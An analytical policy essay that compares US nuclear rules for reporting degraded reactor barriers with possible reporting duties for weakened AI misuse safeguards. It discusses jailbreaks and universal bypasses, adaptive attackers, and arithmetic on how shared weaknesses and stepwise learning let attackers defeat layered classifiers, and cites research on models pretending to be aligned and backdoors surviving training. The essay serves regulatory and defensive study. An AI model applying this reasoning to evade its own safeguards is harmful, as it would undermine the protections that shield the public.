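# Nuclear Barrier Reporting and AI Safeguards Under Deliberate Attack

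## The comparison between nuclear barriers and AI safeguards

Nuclear power plants in the United States must tell their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when a barrier that holds back radioactive material has seriously degraded. The duty applies even if nothing has leaked and nobody was in danger. Some people who work on AI policy want developers of the most capable AI systems to have a similar duty to report seriously weakened safeguards, the measures that stop a system from helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A regulator would then learn about weak safeguards before anyone was harmed.

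The two kinds of protection fail for different reasons, though. Nuclear barriers mostly degrade through wear, random faults and causes that affect several layers at once. AI safeguards mostly fail because people go looking for ways around them. That difference might ruin the comparison, or it might only change what a reporting rule for AI should contain. (Nuclear specialists use the word "safeguards" too, but for other things, chiefly the inspections and accounting that stop anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons.)

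### The three barriers of a reactor

Three barriers separate a power reactor's ceramic uranium fuel pellets from the outside world. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists them from the inside out. The first is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that enclose the pellets. The second is the steel reactor vessel around the fuel, roughly nine inches to a foot thick, which together with the piping of the primary cooling system keeps the cooling water in. The third is the containment building, whose concrete and steel walls are up to several feet thick. Regulators call these the plant's principal safety barriers.

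The loss of a nuclear barrier is a fairly concrete event. *Containment Barriers*, a page for the public from the Arizona Emergency Information Network, describes the loss of the cladding as damage that may let radiation into the reactor's coolant. The coolant barrier is lost when radioactive water leaks from the vessel or radioactive steam escapes through a valve, and containment is lost when radioactive steam leaves the building.

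The barriers sit one inside another, so radioactive material has to get through all three to reach the public. If the cladding cracks but the vessel and containment building are sound, nobody outside the plant is hurt. The regulator still wants to know, because the plant has one barrier fewer than its designers counted on. Each barrier also has a specification, such as a wall thickness or a permitted leakage rate, that inspectors can measure it against. A barrier that performs below its specification is in a degraded condition.

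### The layers of AI safeguards

AI developers add safeguards partly because they cannot be sure what their models would help people do without them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

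The layer closest to the model is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security practitioners, notes that every frontier model (the most capable models) ships with such training. Classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model. Anthropic says the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Monitoring works more slowly. Staff or software check usage for signs of misuse, and the company can then close an account. Access control determines who may use a model or its riskiest abilities.

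Developers also have to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and lists the security of the weights among their shared components. The other layers depend on this security because someone who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers, monitoring or access control, and can retrain it to stop refusing. One theft would then defeat several supposedly independent layers, which reactor engineers would call a common-cause failure.

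No gauge can measure a classifier the way one can measure a steel wall. A classifier's specification is whatever its developer claims for it, perhaps the share of dangerous requests it should block, and the developer may claim very little. "Degraded" therefore has a much less settled meaning for an AI safeguard than for a reactor barrier, even when no one is attacking the safeguard.

### Bypasses and adaptive adversaries

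A bypass, commonly called a "jailbreak", is a way of getting an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic uses "jailbreak" for unusual ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaking to exploiting a software vulnerability and expects developers will never fully solve the problem.

A narrow bypass works on a few requests, while a universal bypass is a single technique that works on most of the prohibited requests in a domain, or across several domains. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A narrow bypass can still have large consequences. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the US government restricted access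 to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 over what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Bypasses also differ in attack effort, which is the time, money, skill or number of attempts needed to find and use one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and the testers found no universal bypass for either below an estimated $14,000.

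AI Frontiers, however, mentions a universal bypass that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two findings are compatible. Such a test sets a lower bound on the effort needed for the attacks that the testers tried. It cannot show that no bypass exists, and someone with another idea or more resources may find one.

The person most likely to do so is an adaptive adversary, an attacker who studies a particular defence and changes the attack in response to what the defence does. Corrosion in a pipe does not adapt in this way. A developer can test a classifier against a fixed list of known attacks and publish a respectable score, but that score is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform against someone who watches which requests it blocks and works around them.

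### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

Writers on AI policy who draw on nuclear power take quite different ideas from it, and the objection about attackers applies more strongly to some of these ideas than to others.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes a legal reporting duty for AI developers, modelled on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. The case would consist of specific claims, each supported by evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help a technically able person who is not a security expert to find and exploit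 software vulnerabilities, and might cite a study in which novices with the system did no better than novices without it.

After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident, and the developer has to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency can then coordinate a response, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to change its safety procedures. Ortega gives the example of a company that has claimed its system cannot meaningfully help a non-expert with a certain kind of attack on critical infrastructure. If the company then finds the system coaching a user for such an attack on an electricity substation, it has to report the incident because the claim is false.

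Ortega takes two features in particular from the nuclear rules. Their criteria are clear before anything happens, and they cover events in which nobody was harmed. In 2024 a Connecticut utility notified the NRC that the secondary containment of one of its plants was not functional. This structure helps keep radioactive material from escaping after a core meltdown, and the utility had to report the problem even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming. Ortega contrasts such rules with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" various harms. Staff on duty at an AI company may be unable to judge that quickly, especially if no expert in the threatened sector is on call.

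Ortega treats nuclear power as a good model because of the size of the possible harm. Ortega calls nuclear power, aviation, risky biology and frontier AI "security-critical" because the worst accident or attack in each could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, the paper cites a 1975 study for the NRC with an upper bound of 3,000 deaths shortly after an accident. Harm on this scale is a good reason to want a comparably serious reporting duty for AI, but it gives little reason to expect similar criteria to work. A criterion has to fit the way a protection fails, and similar death tolls are not evidence that protections fail in similar ways. The failures differ in Ortega's own examples, where the nuclear cases concern equipment and accidents and the AI cases mostly involve a malicious user.

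Ortega also leaves two difficulties partly open. Developers would have an incentive to put as few claims as possible into their cases, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist at least on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper also sets no standard of evidence for when an event "weakens" a claim. This second difficulty looks more serious for safeguards under attack, since on a strict reading a single successful bypass weakens almost any claim that a safeguard works.

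Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, instead borrow the design principle of defence in depth, which means building several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one alone. Nuclear engineers have developed three rules for it. Layers should be independent, so that one cause cannot defeat several together, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 when the tsunami disabled the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Layers should also be diverse in design, in case one type of equipment has an undetected fault, and there should be backups.

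Ee and colleagues think these principles useful for AI, but they advise against copying the nuclear measures and list two differences that limit the transfer:

- Reactors are hardware and AI systems are software. Engineers can estimate how often a piece of hardware will fail. Software failures tend to come from the system as a whole, which makes the chance that an AI safeguard fails much harder to assess, and a second copy of the same software adds little protection.
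- Reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow one course, from a core meltdown to the spread of radioactive material. AI systems vary far more in how they work and how they fail.

They add, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that operators can put a reactor in a safe state by shutting it down. An AI company can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so the contrast with AI is weaker in that case. The contrast holds in full when other people already have the model's weights.

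That list omits attackers, but Ee and colleagues cite them a few pages later in the same paper as a reason for preferring cybersecurity as a model. They write that defenders in cybersecurity and AI face determined adversaries, from sophisticated, well-funded groups to large numbers of casual attackers, whereas the threat in many other fields that use defence in depth is "more static". Their example of casual attackers is the Twitter users who got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce highly offensive content within 24 hours of its launch in 2016. This point about adversaries is the main premise of the case against nuclear reporting criteria, though Ee and colleagues never apply it to reporting.

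A third loan appears in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal that carries no issuer's name. It would have the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies draw up a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. The models for the scale are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each level would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would bring its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies with full access to facilities and models, on the pattern of federal oversight at large banks and nuclear plants. (The NRC has kept at least two inspectors at every plant since the Three Mile Island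 accident of 1979, Ortega notes.)

A hazard scale grades how dangerous a model is, but does not specify how a company or an examiner would tell that a required safeguard was no longer good enough. The proposal requires only defence contractors to disclose "significant security or safety incidents", and it does not define when a bypass would be significant.

Some writers reject nuclear analogies altogether. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that they are steering AI policy off course. But the Manhattan Project was a weapons programme, so doubts about reasoning from it mostly don't apply to the reporting rules of civilian reactors. Anyone arguing against those rules as a model would need to address how protections fail.

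### The argument against the comparison

That argument has four premises, the last of which draws on the other three.

1. Regulators wrote the nuclear reporting criteria for failures that nobody intends. Metal corrodes, valves stick and floods disable equipment, and none of these chooses its target.
2. AI safeguards fail because someone searches for a weakness. How often they fail depends on who is searching, how hard and with what budget, as well as on the safeguard.
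3. A bypass was there before anyone found it, so every discovered bypass is a latent degraded condition. A latent condition is a weakness that is already present but has not yet shown itself in a failure. If a bypass is like a software vulnerability, the flaw was in the product on the day of release, and the discoverer only brought it to light.
4. Criteria of the nuclear kind would therefore require reports of everything or of nothing useful.

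The last premise describes a dilemma. If the reporting trigger, the fact that obliges a company to report, were the existence of a weakness, the research that AI Frontiers cites would alone have produced tens to hundreds of reports about two models, counting only universal bypasses. Under Ortega's scheme, each one might start a 24-hour deadline. An agency that received them all would learn little beyond the already known fact that safeguards have weaknesses.

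If the regulator raised the threshold and required reports only when safeguards perform far below their specification, the developers with the vaguest claims would report least, because a developer that has promised little can hardly fall short of its promise. Requiring reports only after actual harm would reduce their number further, but it would lose the early warning that made the nuclear model attractive.

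The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, attackers would still make AI safeguards different from reactor barriers, but a regulator could try to separate the bypasses that reveal a degraded safeguard from those that do not. The prospect of a flood of reports is also less decisive than it sounds. Writing in 2023, Ee and colleagues counted about 20,000 new vulnerabilities disclosed each year in common software products. Defenders more or less coped by sorting the critical ones from the rest.

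## What nuclear rules count as a degraded barrier

Premise 1, that regulators wrote the nuclear reporting criteria for unintended failures, is about half right. The NRC's guidance on the three barriers is mostly about damaged metal. But other criteria cover mistakes in a plant's design, which an operator may have to report even when every component is working normally.

The criteria are in two federal regulations: 10 CFR 50.72 (section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), which covers telephone notifications, and 10 CFR 50.73, which covers the written reports that follow. Both date from 1983, when the NRC rewrote its requirements partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island. *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, a 2013 NRC manual better known as NUREG-1022 Revision 3, explains how to apply the two regulations. NRC staff use the reports to handle emergencies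 and to look for weaknesses that several plants may share and small events that could be precursors of serious ones.

### The criteria and their deadlines

Most of the relevant criteria begin with the words "any event or condition". A condition can last for years without anything happening, so the rules cover much more than accidents.

Paragraphs 50.72(b)(3)(ii) and 50.73(a)(2)(ii) require an operator to report when the plant, "including its principal safety barriers", is seriously degraded, or when it is "in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". An unanalyzed condition is, roughly, one that the plant's safety analysis does not cover, so nobody has shown that the plant would cope with an accident in that state. One of the NRC's examples is a build-up of voids (pockets without liquid) that could stop the cooling system from carrying enough heat away from the core.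 The operator need not report voids that an earlier analysis has shown to be harmless.

Another criterion covers anything that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of a system. The relevant functions are shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident.

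Two more criteria address common-cause failure, in which a single cause affects several pieces of equipment. Plants usually have two or more "trains" for an important safety function, each a set of equipment that can perform the function alone. An operator must report when a single cause disables two independent trains of one system, or at least one train in each of several systems. It must also report when a single cause could have prevented trains in different systems from performing their functions, even if those trains were never meant to be independent of each other.

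| What the operator must report | Telephone notification | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, including its principal safety barriers, seriously degraded | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Event or condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, if this is still true at the time of discovery | 60 days |
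| Single cause that disabled independent trains | None under this criterion | 60 days |
| Single cause that could have prevented safety functions in different systems | None under this criterion | 60 days |

The reporting deadlines depend on how soon the regulator might have to act. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the rule that set them, requires reports within one hour only for declared emergencies and a few authorised departures from operating limits. Operators have four hours to report events that the NRC may want to follow as they unfold, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown. They have eight hours to report matters on which the NRC may need to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection. A seriously degraded barrier belongs in this last group.

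In 2000, comments on the draft rule included a request to limit the "could have prevented" criterion to conditions that actually "are" preventing a system from working. The NRC refused, saying that the criterion covers a system that would have failed if the plant had needed it, whether or not the need arose. It added that operators do not have to assume a further random failure beyond the condition they found. An operator therefore takes the plant as it is, supposes that an accident calls on the system, and works out whether the system would have done its job. The operator does not have to estimate how often such accidents happen or how likely the weakness was to arise. This makes it hard to read the criteria as covering only random breakdowns.

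### How serious is "seriously degraded"?

Neither regulation defines "seriously" or "significantly". When a commenter complained about this before the 2000 rule, the NRC replied that examples had served in place of a definition since 1983 and were sufficient. The current examples are in Supplement 2 to NUREG-1022, which the NRC published in September 2024 to replace the manual's section on degraded and unanalyzed conditions.

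For the barriers, Supplement 2 is concerned with material problems, chemical or metallurgical, that cause abnormal degradation or abnormal stress. It has five examples:

- fuel cladding failures that exceed the expected number, are widespread or unique, or have unexpected causes
- flaws in the metal or welds of the primary coolant system that do not meet the acceptance standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME)
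- steam generator tubes, which form part of the coolant boundary in many reactors, that miss the performance criteria in the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence)
- a surge of pressure while the reactor is cool that breaks the limits protecting the vessel from fracture
- a loss of containment function, including a test in which the building leaks more than its technical specifications permit.

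Operators judge almost every item against a number or a published standard. The exception is the cladding, where the operator compares the failures with what it expected. Two cases in Supplement 2 show how much the outcomes can differ.

In one case, radiation readings during operation suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed. After shutdown, the operator found about 300 rods with holes through the cladding, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Most of the holes were pinhole-sized. Workers had left machining debris behind after repairs during the previous refuelling, and it had lodged among the rods and slowly rubbed through the cladding. Far more rods had failed than expected, so the operator had to report the failures.

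In the other case, tests on fuel during a shutdown pointed to four confirmed leaks and twelve possible ones. Further tests and an evaluation with the fuel's manufacturer found no additional failures. The suspicious readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The event was not reportable because the cladding, even with four confirmed leaks, was not severely degraded.

Not every fault in a steam generator tube is reportable either. The NRC does not consider a tube severely degraded as long as it meets the requirements for structural strength and for leakage in an accident, even if it is worn enough to meet the plant's criteria for repair and the operator has not yet repaired or plugged it. Supplement 2 also excludes "normal and expected wear or degradation", such as the failure of a part whose wear the operator's maintenance programme already treats as acceptable.

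The rules exclude ordinary wear, so the operator reports deterioration only when it exceeds what the engineers allowed for. This is awkward for premise 1, because it would be odd to exclude ordinary deterioration from rules that existed mainly to catch it.

### When the clock starts

The reporting deadline depends on when the operator is considered to have discovered the problem. Under the general rule in the 2013 manual, if a technician notices a problem and an engineer reviews it some days later, the 60 days for the written report run from the day the technician saw it. But the NRC allows for an evaluation when someone finds an existing condition that nobody had recognised before. The operator should then work at a pace that fits the possible danger, and should report once there are significant doubts about whether the equipment would work.

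Supplement 2 defines discovery more loosely for degraded and unanalyzed conditions. If the condition is obvious, discovery is when it occurs or when someone finds that it has occurred. If the matter needs more study, discovery is when the operator completes the evaluation that confirms the condition. The operator with the four leaking fuel samples called the NRC after the first round of tests, but the 2024 definition did not require a call at that stage.

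The NRC made the change because operators were reporting conditions that they later found didn't qualify, then retracting the notifications. It had examined its data on submitted and retracted notifications and met with the industry, whose trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had petitioned in 2018 for changes to the telephone rule. The change reduces false alarms, but it also lets an operator with a real problem lawfully stay silent for as long as a reasonable evaluation takes. The only limit is an instruction that the effort should match the potential significance of the issue. That looks tolerable for a slow process like corrosion in a plant that is already shut down. It would be a much larger concession where someone could exploit the weakness during the evaluation, and Ortega's 24-hour deadline for AI developers would need its own provision for how long a developer may evaluate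 a problem before reporting it.

Sometimes an operator analyses a condition, concludes that the equipment would work, and later finds the analysis wrong. The condition then counts as discovered when the revised analysis concludes that the equipment would not work, even though the plant itself has not changed. The operator must also report a condition that has since gone away if it existed at any time in the three years before discovery, although some criteria then require only the written report.

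### Two corroded barriers and a set of breakers

Supplement 2 describes a case of plain wear in which six flanges leaked on top of a reactor vessel, where the mechanisms that drive the control rods are attached. The reactor was shut down but still hot. The flanges leaked because their gaskets had slowly deteriorated with age. One flange had eroded and become pitted. When workers removed the metal ring beneath it, they found that about half of one section of the ring had corroded away, and that two of the section's four bolt holes no longer gripped their bolts at all.

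The event was reportable because the damage to the coolant boundary exceeded what the ASME standard allows, even though ageing gaskets sound like normal and expected wear. The operator replaced the drive mechanism and fitted gaskets of a new design to all six.

The best-known American example of a corroded barrier is much worse. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor vessel's head, its heavy steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that carry the control rod drives through the head. Over several years, the acid had eaten through some six inches of steel, leaving only the vessel's stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back the coolant at that spot. The lining didn't burst, so the plant avoided a large loss of coolant.

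Davis-Besse fits premise 1 well, and the damage was physical and measurable. An inspector who compared the thickness of the remaining metal with the design thickness would have had little doubt that the barrier was seriously degraded.

A design error can make equipment count as inoperable even if it has never failed. The NRC describes a plant with circuit breakers that would have to work after a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the reactor loses the water that cools it. Such an accident would expose the breakers to high radiation, and they were not qualified for it. Equipment is qualified for an environment when someone has shown, usually by testing or analysis, that it will work there. The breakers might have worked perfectly in normal service, and no accident had tested them, but the NRC still counts them as inoperable. Because one mistake affected several supposedly independent breakers,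 the case fell under the criterion on independent trains.

A wiring error produced a similar problem at another plant. Valves on pipes that pass through the containment wall have to close tightly in an accident. Because of the error, the valve motors stopped when the valves reached a certain position, instead of running until the valves were fully shut. The same error affected valves that were meant to back each other up. An operator at the control panel would presumably have seen the valves close on command.

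The same logic covers weaknesses that would matter only in an earthquake. Suppose an emergency diesel generator starts without fault in every monthly test, but its control panel lacks the braces it needs to survive the strongest earthquake the plant must withstand. Under the 2000 rule, the operator must report the missing braces if there is reasonable doubt that the generator would work during and after such an earthquake, and if the weakness has lasted longer than the technical specifications allow.

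These are latent conditions, present from the day somebody drew the wrong diagram or ordered the wrong part. Under the regulations, events covered by the safety-function criterion "may include" the discovery of inadequacies in design, analysis, fabrication or construction. It doesn't matter who finds them or how. The NRC says it sees no basis for treating discrepancies found in a review of design documents differently from any other reportable item. An engineer checking old calculations can therefore discover a condition that the plant must report within eight hours.

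### The reports the NRC gave up in 2000

According to the argument against the comparison, AI would produce a flood of reports. The NRC had some experience of this problem. Until January 2001, its rules had a separate criterion that required plants to report any condition "outside the design basis of the plant". The design basis is the set of conditions and events that a plant must formally be able to withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength or the break of a large coolant pipe. Even departures that hardly affected safety were reportable. In a paper for the commissioners, NRC staff acknowledged that the criterion had sometimes led to reports of events with little safety significance.

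The 2000 amendments deleted the criterion that required plants to report being outside their design basis. A plant now has to report such a condition only if it is serious enough to meet one of the remaining criteria, for example because a barrier is seriously degraded or a system could not have performed its function.

The NRC had first proposed to fill the gap with a new criterion for individual components. Operators would have had to report any component whose ability to do its job was "significantly degraded" if the same problem could reasonably be expected in similar components elsewhere in the plant. Most commenters, nearly all of them utilities, objected strongly, arguing that people would interpret "significantly degraded" very differently and that operators would have to screen every component failure. The agency then replaced the proposal with the criterion on a single cause that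 affects different systems. It estimated that the change would reduce the number of reports on balance, since most of the events still covered were already reportable under the old rule.

For similar reasons, operators no longer had to report a late test of safety equipment if the equipment passed once they ran it. They also didn't have to report most conditions that had ended more than three years before anyone noticed, or a violation of the plant's technical specifications if the specifications had changed in the meantime to permit it.

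The NRC did, however, consider some events that caused little harm significant enough to report. It kept the written report for very small releases of radioactive material because it held that even a tiny release from a power reactor indicates a breakdown in the operator's programme for controlling releases. It also kept written or telephone reports of safety systems starting up for no good reason, because it needed the data to estimate the equipment's reliability. Commenters had warned that such reports would alarm the public. The agency answered that operators had been filing them since 1983 and that it had seen no sign of undue alarm.

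Pressure to cut the reports has continued. In response to the industry's petition, NRC staff warned that dropping some notifications could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events, but they accepted that updating the rule could reduce unnecessary work. In *Proposed Rule* (June 2024), Furstenau asked the commissioners to approve a draft that would eliminate some of the non-emergency criteria. The NRC's slides for that draft, *50.72 Proposed Rule*, list the telephone report for conditions that could have prevented a safety function as one of those to be eliminated. The telephone reports for degraded and unanalyzed conditions would stay, with clearer guidance.

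In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broader overhaul of reactor regulation that would update the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), had set the proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November. The proposal came out four months late, which made the November date difficult to meet. Anyone borrowing from the nuclear rules is using a system whose regulator thinks it still collects too much of some kinds of information.

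### Where the rules rely on judgment

Even with the examples and the codes, operators have to decide many cases using what the NRC calls engineering judgment. The NRC says this can be a documented analysis or simply the view of a technically qualified person, depending on how complex and serious the matter is. The agency expects "a logical thought process" and recommends writing down who made the judgment and why, though the rule does not require a written record.

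One of the harder examples in the 2000 rule is a valve with a crack three-quarters of the way through its stem. The stem had not broken, but an evaluation showed that the crack would grow. The cause was an unsuitable material, which workers had also installed at the same time in a similar valve in another system. The plant may have to report this as a single cause affecting two systems, depending on the condition of the second valve. If that valve's stem was still sound, the answer depends on whether routine maintenance would have caught the problem in time, and competent engineers could disagree about that.

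In a second example, an annual inspection found damaged bearings on both of a plant's emergency diesel generators. Both generators had been running before the inspection, but the operator had to report the damage because there was reasonable doubt that they could have run for as long as an emergency might require.

The system has some protection against operators who judge in their own favour. Since 1983 the Commission's policy has been that operators should report when in doubt. An operator can withdraw a telephone notification, but the NRC keeps it on file with the explanation. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires operators to pass on information with significant implications for public health and safety within two working days, even if no other reporting rule applies. An operator cannot avoid this duty by never declaring the information significant, because the work it put into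 evaluating the information can show that it recognised the significance.

The 2024 definition of discovery lets an operator resolve its doubts before reporting, which is in some tension with "if in doubt, report." Operators now have an official reason to wait in the same cases where the old policy told them to call. But a nuclear engineer who has to decide whether a flaw is serious can at least consult the ASME code, the plant's technical specifications and some forty years of reported cases. An engineer at an AI company who had to decide whether a classifier was "seriously degraded" would have no such body of precedent.

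### The design basis as a yardstick

None of the criteria on degraded barriers or lost safety functions requires the cause to be accidental, which is what matters for premise 1. Causes do matter in other ways, since normal wear is excluded, an unexpected cause can make a small number of cladding failures reportable, and a shared cause is more serious than an isolated one. But if a saboteur drilled a hole in the containment building, the containment would be seriously degraded within the plain meaning of the rule, regardless of the separate reports that operators owe for security events.

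The criteria depend on a settled account of what the plant has to withstand, called the design basis. The breakers counted as inoperable because the design basis includes a loss-of-coolant accident, and engineers had worked out how much radiation it would produce. The missing braces matter because the plant has to survive an earthquake of a stated size. For the barriers, the account is even more specific and includes permitted leakage rates and the size of acceptable flaws in a weld. Since 2001, operators have not had to report a departure from the design basis merely because it is a departure, but they still use the design basis to judge whether a safety function would have failed. An operator cannot lower this standard on its own, because the technical specifications are part of its licence and an outside body writes the ASME code.

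Premise 1 therefore gives the argument against the comparison less support than it seems to. The nuclear rules routinely cover hidden flaws that someone finds by looking for them, and the NRC has already abandoned a trigger that came close to requiring a report of every flaw. The harder problem is that AI lacks a standard for judging when a safeguard is degraded. A developer's claims about its system could serve as that standard, as Ortega proposes, but a claim that a classifier blocks dangerous requests does not specify what the classifier has to withstand. The claim would also have to state how skilled an attacker the developer assumes, and how much time and money that attacker can spend.

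## Random failure, shared causes and deliberate search

Any claim about an AI safeguard should state how much time and money the attacker has, because these change how often the safeguard fails. Premise 2 of the argument against the comparison depends on this effect, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size.

Suppose an AI system has three layers of protection: refusal training in the model, a classifier that checks each request, and a second classifier that checks each answer. Each layer misses 1 dangerous attempt in 100, a figure invented for illustration. The same three layers can be extremely safe or rather weak, depending on what causes the misses.

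### Independent misses

If the misses are independent, all three layers miss the same attempt 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million attempts. Independence is a strong assumption. It means that when the model fails to refuse a dangerous request, each classifier is still as likely to catch it as any other dangerous request.

For a reactor, that calculation is almost enough. Accidents that require the protective systems are rare, and nobody deliberately causes another one after the protection works. If a plant had one such accident a year and its protection failed one time in a million, the protection would fail once every million years on average.

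An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a chance p of getting past all the layers, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that every attempt fails. If p is one in a million, an attacker who makes a million attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At one attempt every three seconds, a million attempts would take about 35 days.

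The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attacker learns nothing from failures, and that nobody intervenes. A company can make the last assumption false fairly easily. If it closes each account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker needs 50,000 accounts to make a million attempts.

The formula also assumes that misses vary from one attempt to the next, which isn't true of many equipment faults. If 1 valve in 100 is wired incorrectly, that valve fails every time and the other 99 keep working. "1 in 100" is then the share of valves that are faulty, and repeated attempts on a sound valve don't make a failure more likely.

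### Shared causes

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. According to Ee and colleagues, that bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up made two more ineffective, and only the last held. Multiplying the mechanisms' four small failure probabilities would have badly understated the danger, because a single accident disabled three of them.

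The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for common-cause failure. It assumes that a fraction of each layer's failures, called beta, comes from causes that defeat every layer in the group at once, and that the rest occur independently. If beta is 0.1 and each of three layers misses 1 in 100 attempts, a shared miss happens in 0.1 × 0.01 of attempts, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that three independent misses coincide is 0.009³, or less than one in a million, which hardly affects the total.

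Together the layers therefore miss about 1 attempt in 1,000, a thousand times as many as if their failures were fully independent. An attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within about 1,000 attempts, which take 50 minutes at the same pace as before. This again assumes that each attempt has the same chance of hitting the shared weakness.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer. Most American nuclear risk models use more detailed versions, in which a shared cause may disable two components but not a third. But the simple version makes it clear that the number of layers hardly matters. Ten layers with a beta of 0.1 would still miss about 1 attempt in 1,000.

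Nuclear analysts estimate such factors from records of past failures and update them periodically. Other industries often use expert checklists about a system's design and operation. Both look for anything that lets one cause affect several components, such as a common design, the same maintenance or a shared environment. AI developers have no comparable failure records, so the 0.1 is illustrative. With a factor of 0.5, the three layers would miss 1 attempt in 200.

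*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far AI safety techniques share causes of failure. It begins with ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent (a beta of zero), all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated (a beta of one), all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

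The paper compares seven alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. In one condition, models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned. In another, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

The techniques that are cheapest for companies to adopt share nearly all their weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. A variant uses ratings from another AI system. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that weak-to-strong training and the variant with AI ratings are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and that human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. They attribute the overlap mainly to the standard training process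 that all three techniques depend on.

Dung and Mai base these judgments on theory and call them exploratory. Their paper is also not entirely consistent about whether a technique called iterated amplification is subject to the problem of models that pretend to be aligned. They do cite one relevant experiment, in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

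These findings are about alignment, so they do not directly measure safeguards against misuse, but the mechanism probably carries over. If one company trains a model to refuse and builds its classifiers from similar models and data, the model and the classifiers could easily misjudge the same requests.

Dung and Mai also say researchers should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable techniques with familiar ones. The worked example supports this. With a beta of 0.1, adding a fourth layer that misses 1 attempt in 100 and has the same shared weakness leaves the overall miss rate at about 1 in 1,000. Adding a layer that misses 1 attempt in 10 but shares no weakness with the others cuts it to about 1 in 10,000.

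Beta is less stable under attack. A flood reaches whichever layers happen to be exposed, but an attacker can search for a weakness that many defences share. In the SolarWinds attack, which Ee and colleagues also describe, hackers linked to Russia used one software provider's update process to get past standard defences and infect 18,000 companies. Records of how often those companies' systems had crashed together would have been little help in estimating that risk. In the worked example, an attacker who could recognise the kind of attempt that produces shared misses would make only those attempts, raising the success rate well above 1 in 1,000.

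### An attacker who learns

The calculations so far assume that the attacker guesses blindly. An adaptive adversary may be able to defeat the layers one at a time, keep each partial success and then combine them. If each layer misses 1 attempt in 100, getting past one takes 100 attempts on average, and getting past three takes about 300, or 15 minutes. This holds even if the layers' misses are completely independent.

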